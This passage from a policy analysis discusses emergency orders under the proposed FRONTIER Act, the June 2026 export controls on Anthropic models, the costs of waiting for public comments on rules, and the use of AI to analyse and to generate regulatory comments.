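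One provisional and one final order would together last 135 days. That would allow a 60-day comment period on a general rule and leave 75 days for drafting, review and replies, though most agencies would probably need a renewal. The orders' lengths may differ in Trahan's revised version of the bill.

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are the closest real example. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic refused to withdraw its models voluntarily, arguing that the flaw was narrow. When the controls came, it could not block only foreign users in real time, so it removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

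White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls completely. Anthropic said it had blocked the technique that prompted the controls.

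The episode lasted less than three weeks, so a 45-day limit would have made no difference. The duty to state conditions for lifting the order would have mattered more, since much of the dispute was about those conditions. It is also unclear whether a narrow flaw would have met the Act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk.

An order against one company can harm others that nobody consulted. Legion LegalTech, a legal software firm with developers in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access, according to Lau and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act provides a hearing for the developer, but the summary of the bill mentions no equivalent for customers.

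Emergency orders are also meant for imminent catastrophes, so they come late. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps before that point. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. If officials stretch the definition of an emergency to get around this limit, a series of orders could become a general policy that nobody outside the affected companies had commented on.

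Stricter time limits reduce that risk. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt to dangerous models almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would start after 18 months. The orders would cover the most urgent cases while the agency consulted on rules for the rest.

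### What waiting costs

Whether to wait for comments depends on how much harm the delay would do and how likely the draft is to contain a serious mistake. The figures in this example are invented, but they show which assumptions matter most.

Suppose each day without a rule costs $1 million. Waiting 60 days for comments then costs $60 million. Adopting the rule at once avoids that cost but carries a 20 percent chance of a defect costing $400 million, for an expected cost of $80 million. If comments always find the defect, waiting is cheaper.

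An interim rule takes effect immediately and relies on later comments to correct any defects. If agencies always make those corrections, a defect costs $100 million before it is fixed, and the expected cost is $20 million. If agencies never revisit 60 percent of such rules, the average defect costs $280 million and the expected cost rises to $56 million. At that rate an interim rule is only slightly better than waiting, and it becomes worse if agencies fail to revisit more than two-thirds of these rules. The American Action Forum found that agencies never replaced 69 percent of interim rules from the Obama administration.

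The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars, first assuming that commenters always find the defect and then assuming that they find it half the time.

| Choice | $1 million a day, always found | $1 million a day, found half the time | $5 million a day, always found | $5 million a day, found half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 60 days | 60 | 100 | 300 | 340 |
| Adopt at once, no later correction | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
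| Interim rule, always revisited | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Interim rule, 60% never revisited | 56 | 68 | 56 | 68 |

If comments find the defect only half the time, waiting costs more than adopting the rule without consultation. At $1 million a day, waiting costs less than immediate adoption only if comments find the defect more than three-quarters of the time.

The table assumes that comments work equally well before and after adoption, which favors interim rules. If comments before adoption always find the defect, but comments after adoption lead to a correction only half the time even when the agency revisits the rule, the interim rule with 60 percent neglect costs $68 million, compared with $60 million for waiting.

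A 60-day wait is hard to justify at $5 million a day, because it would cost less than immediate adoption only if the chance of a defect exceeded 75 percent. A two-week window would cost $70 million, compared with $80 million for immediate adoption, but it would save money only if people could find the defect in that time.

An end date would limit how long a neglected defect lasts. If the rule expired about when a correction would otherwise have come, the expected cost of defects would fall from $56 million to $20 million. But in the 60 percent of cases that the agency neglected, people would lose the rule's protection until it was replaced. If that protection is worth $1 million a day, the end date saves money only if the average gap is shorter than 60 days, or 12 days at $5 million a day. The threat of losing the rule should make neglect less common, so the real result would probably be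 better than this estimate.

The daily cost of delay is the hardest number to estimate. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it each day puts the cost of delay at $1 million a day, and a 1 in 2,000 chance puts it at $5 million. Probably no one can yet measure the risk from a frontier model precisely enough to tell these apart, but whether a 60-day window looks sensible or reckless depends on which is right. An agency that wants to skip the window also has a reason to choose the higher figure, so it should publish its estimate with the rule.

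### The pace of model releases

Much can change in frontier AI during an ordinary comment period. If a 60-day period had opened with the June 2, 2026 executive order on model reviews, it would have closed on August 1. By then, the government had restricted and then restored access to two Anthropic models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had gone from a limited launch to approval for a broad one in 12 days. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a 60-day period now covers roughly as much development at the company as 120 days did then.

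The effect of new model releases during a comment period depends on the draft. A rule that listed models by name, or based a limit on the best current test score, could be out of date before the comments closed, while a duty to test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons would still apply. New releases could also improve the comments, because people could explain how the draft would apply to models that came out after officials wrote it.

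### AI tools for reading and writing comments

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Using AI this way could save more time than shortening the comment window. The SEC accepted comments on its shareholder voting rule for 31 days, then spent six months considering them. A tool that halved the review would have saved about three months, while skipping the comment window would have saved 31 days.

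*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes using AI at three points. The agency would publish the draft rule with a plain explanation and a chatbot that answers questions and cites the agency's evidence. A second tool would help people work out how the rule would affect them, what evidence they have and what they would prefer instead. After the comment period closed, software would group comments by the issues they raised, so that the agency could answer each issue once and show how it had treated the comments.

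The explanations seem most useful for short consultation periods, because they would let a small organization find the relevant parts of a long draft in hours. The writing tool is riskier because it might push people's concerns into the agency's categories or steer people away from objections the agency would rather not hear. The paper therefore proposes keeping an ordinary free-text form available.

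To group comments accurately, a model must recognize what different people care about. Spangher and colleagues tested a related ability on 558 dockets. They gave language models a proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the answers with the comments people had written. Only 18 to 30 percent of the points in the models' comments matched one made by a human commenter.

The models also agreed more with some groups than with others. The researchers measured how often each model took the same side as human commenters who had addressed the same point. Four of the five models agreed most often with government commenters (public bodies that had commented on the rule), and the fifth agreed most often with industry. Four of the five agreed least often with labor unions. Other human commenters also tended to disagree with the unions, but less often than the models did.

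Asking a model to write as a union member mostly produced more claims and a different stance, while the arguments remained largely procedural and economic. Three-quarters of the unions' own claims were about safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other dockets helped more than giving it a role, raising its match rate from 18 to 25 percent. The researchers concluded that the models lacked information more than instructions.

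The researchers also compared the arguments of one of the models, GPT-5 mini, with people's. Only 5 percent of the model's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of human claims, and 60 percent were procedural, compared with 16 percent of human claims. An official who relied on such a model to predict the public's reaction would probably expect requests for small changes and underestimate the opposition.

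These results may understate what current tools can do. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, was more than a year old when the paper appeared in November 2026, and the researchers ran it with low reasoning effort. The test also measured resemblance to human comments, not quality. More than half of the models' claims were new points on subjects people had raised, and some of those points may have been good.

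For that reason, an agency in a hurry could still use several models to critique a draft before adopting it. In the earlier example, if the review led the agency to fix a quarter of the defects, the expected cost of immediate adoption would fall from $80 million to $60 million, which equals the cost of waiting 60 days at $1 million a day. Nobody knows whether models find a quarter of the defects, and the match rates in the study don't measure this. Models also can't provide information about what happened in a particular workplace or laboratory unless somebody has already written it down.

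### Floods of generated comments

AI also makes it easy to flood a docket with comments. Software can group ordinary form letters fairly easily, but a language model can word every letter differently. In Spangher and colleagues' test, models were much better at imitating the style and framing of human comments than their content, with match rates of 65 to 82 percent. The researchers warn that further improvement could help generated comments get past filters.

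Reworded copies of one argument mostly waste the agency's time. Hundreds of different objections could do more damage, because failing to answer a single significant point can put a rule on hold, as in *Ohio v. EPA*. An opponent could use software to generate plausible technical objections in an afternoon, and officials would have to work out which were serious. Shortening the comment period would be a poor defense, since it would shut out people doing real research long before it stopped the software.

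*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests counting form letters as a sign of public interest but not as technical evidence, and flagging near-identical AI comments from a single source. Commenters can easily evade the second measure by varying their wording and using false names. Checking identities would help, but it could deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as employees of an AI company who disagree with their employer.

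Grouping comments by argument works regardless of who wrote them, and it lets an agency answer a thousand reworded letters with a single response. It can also cause staff to overlook the one letter in a group that contains new evidence. Staff should therefore read a random sample from every group, along with any comment that the software can't assign to a group.
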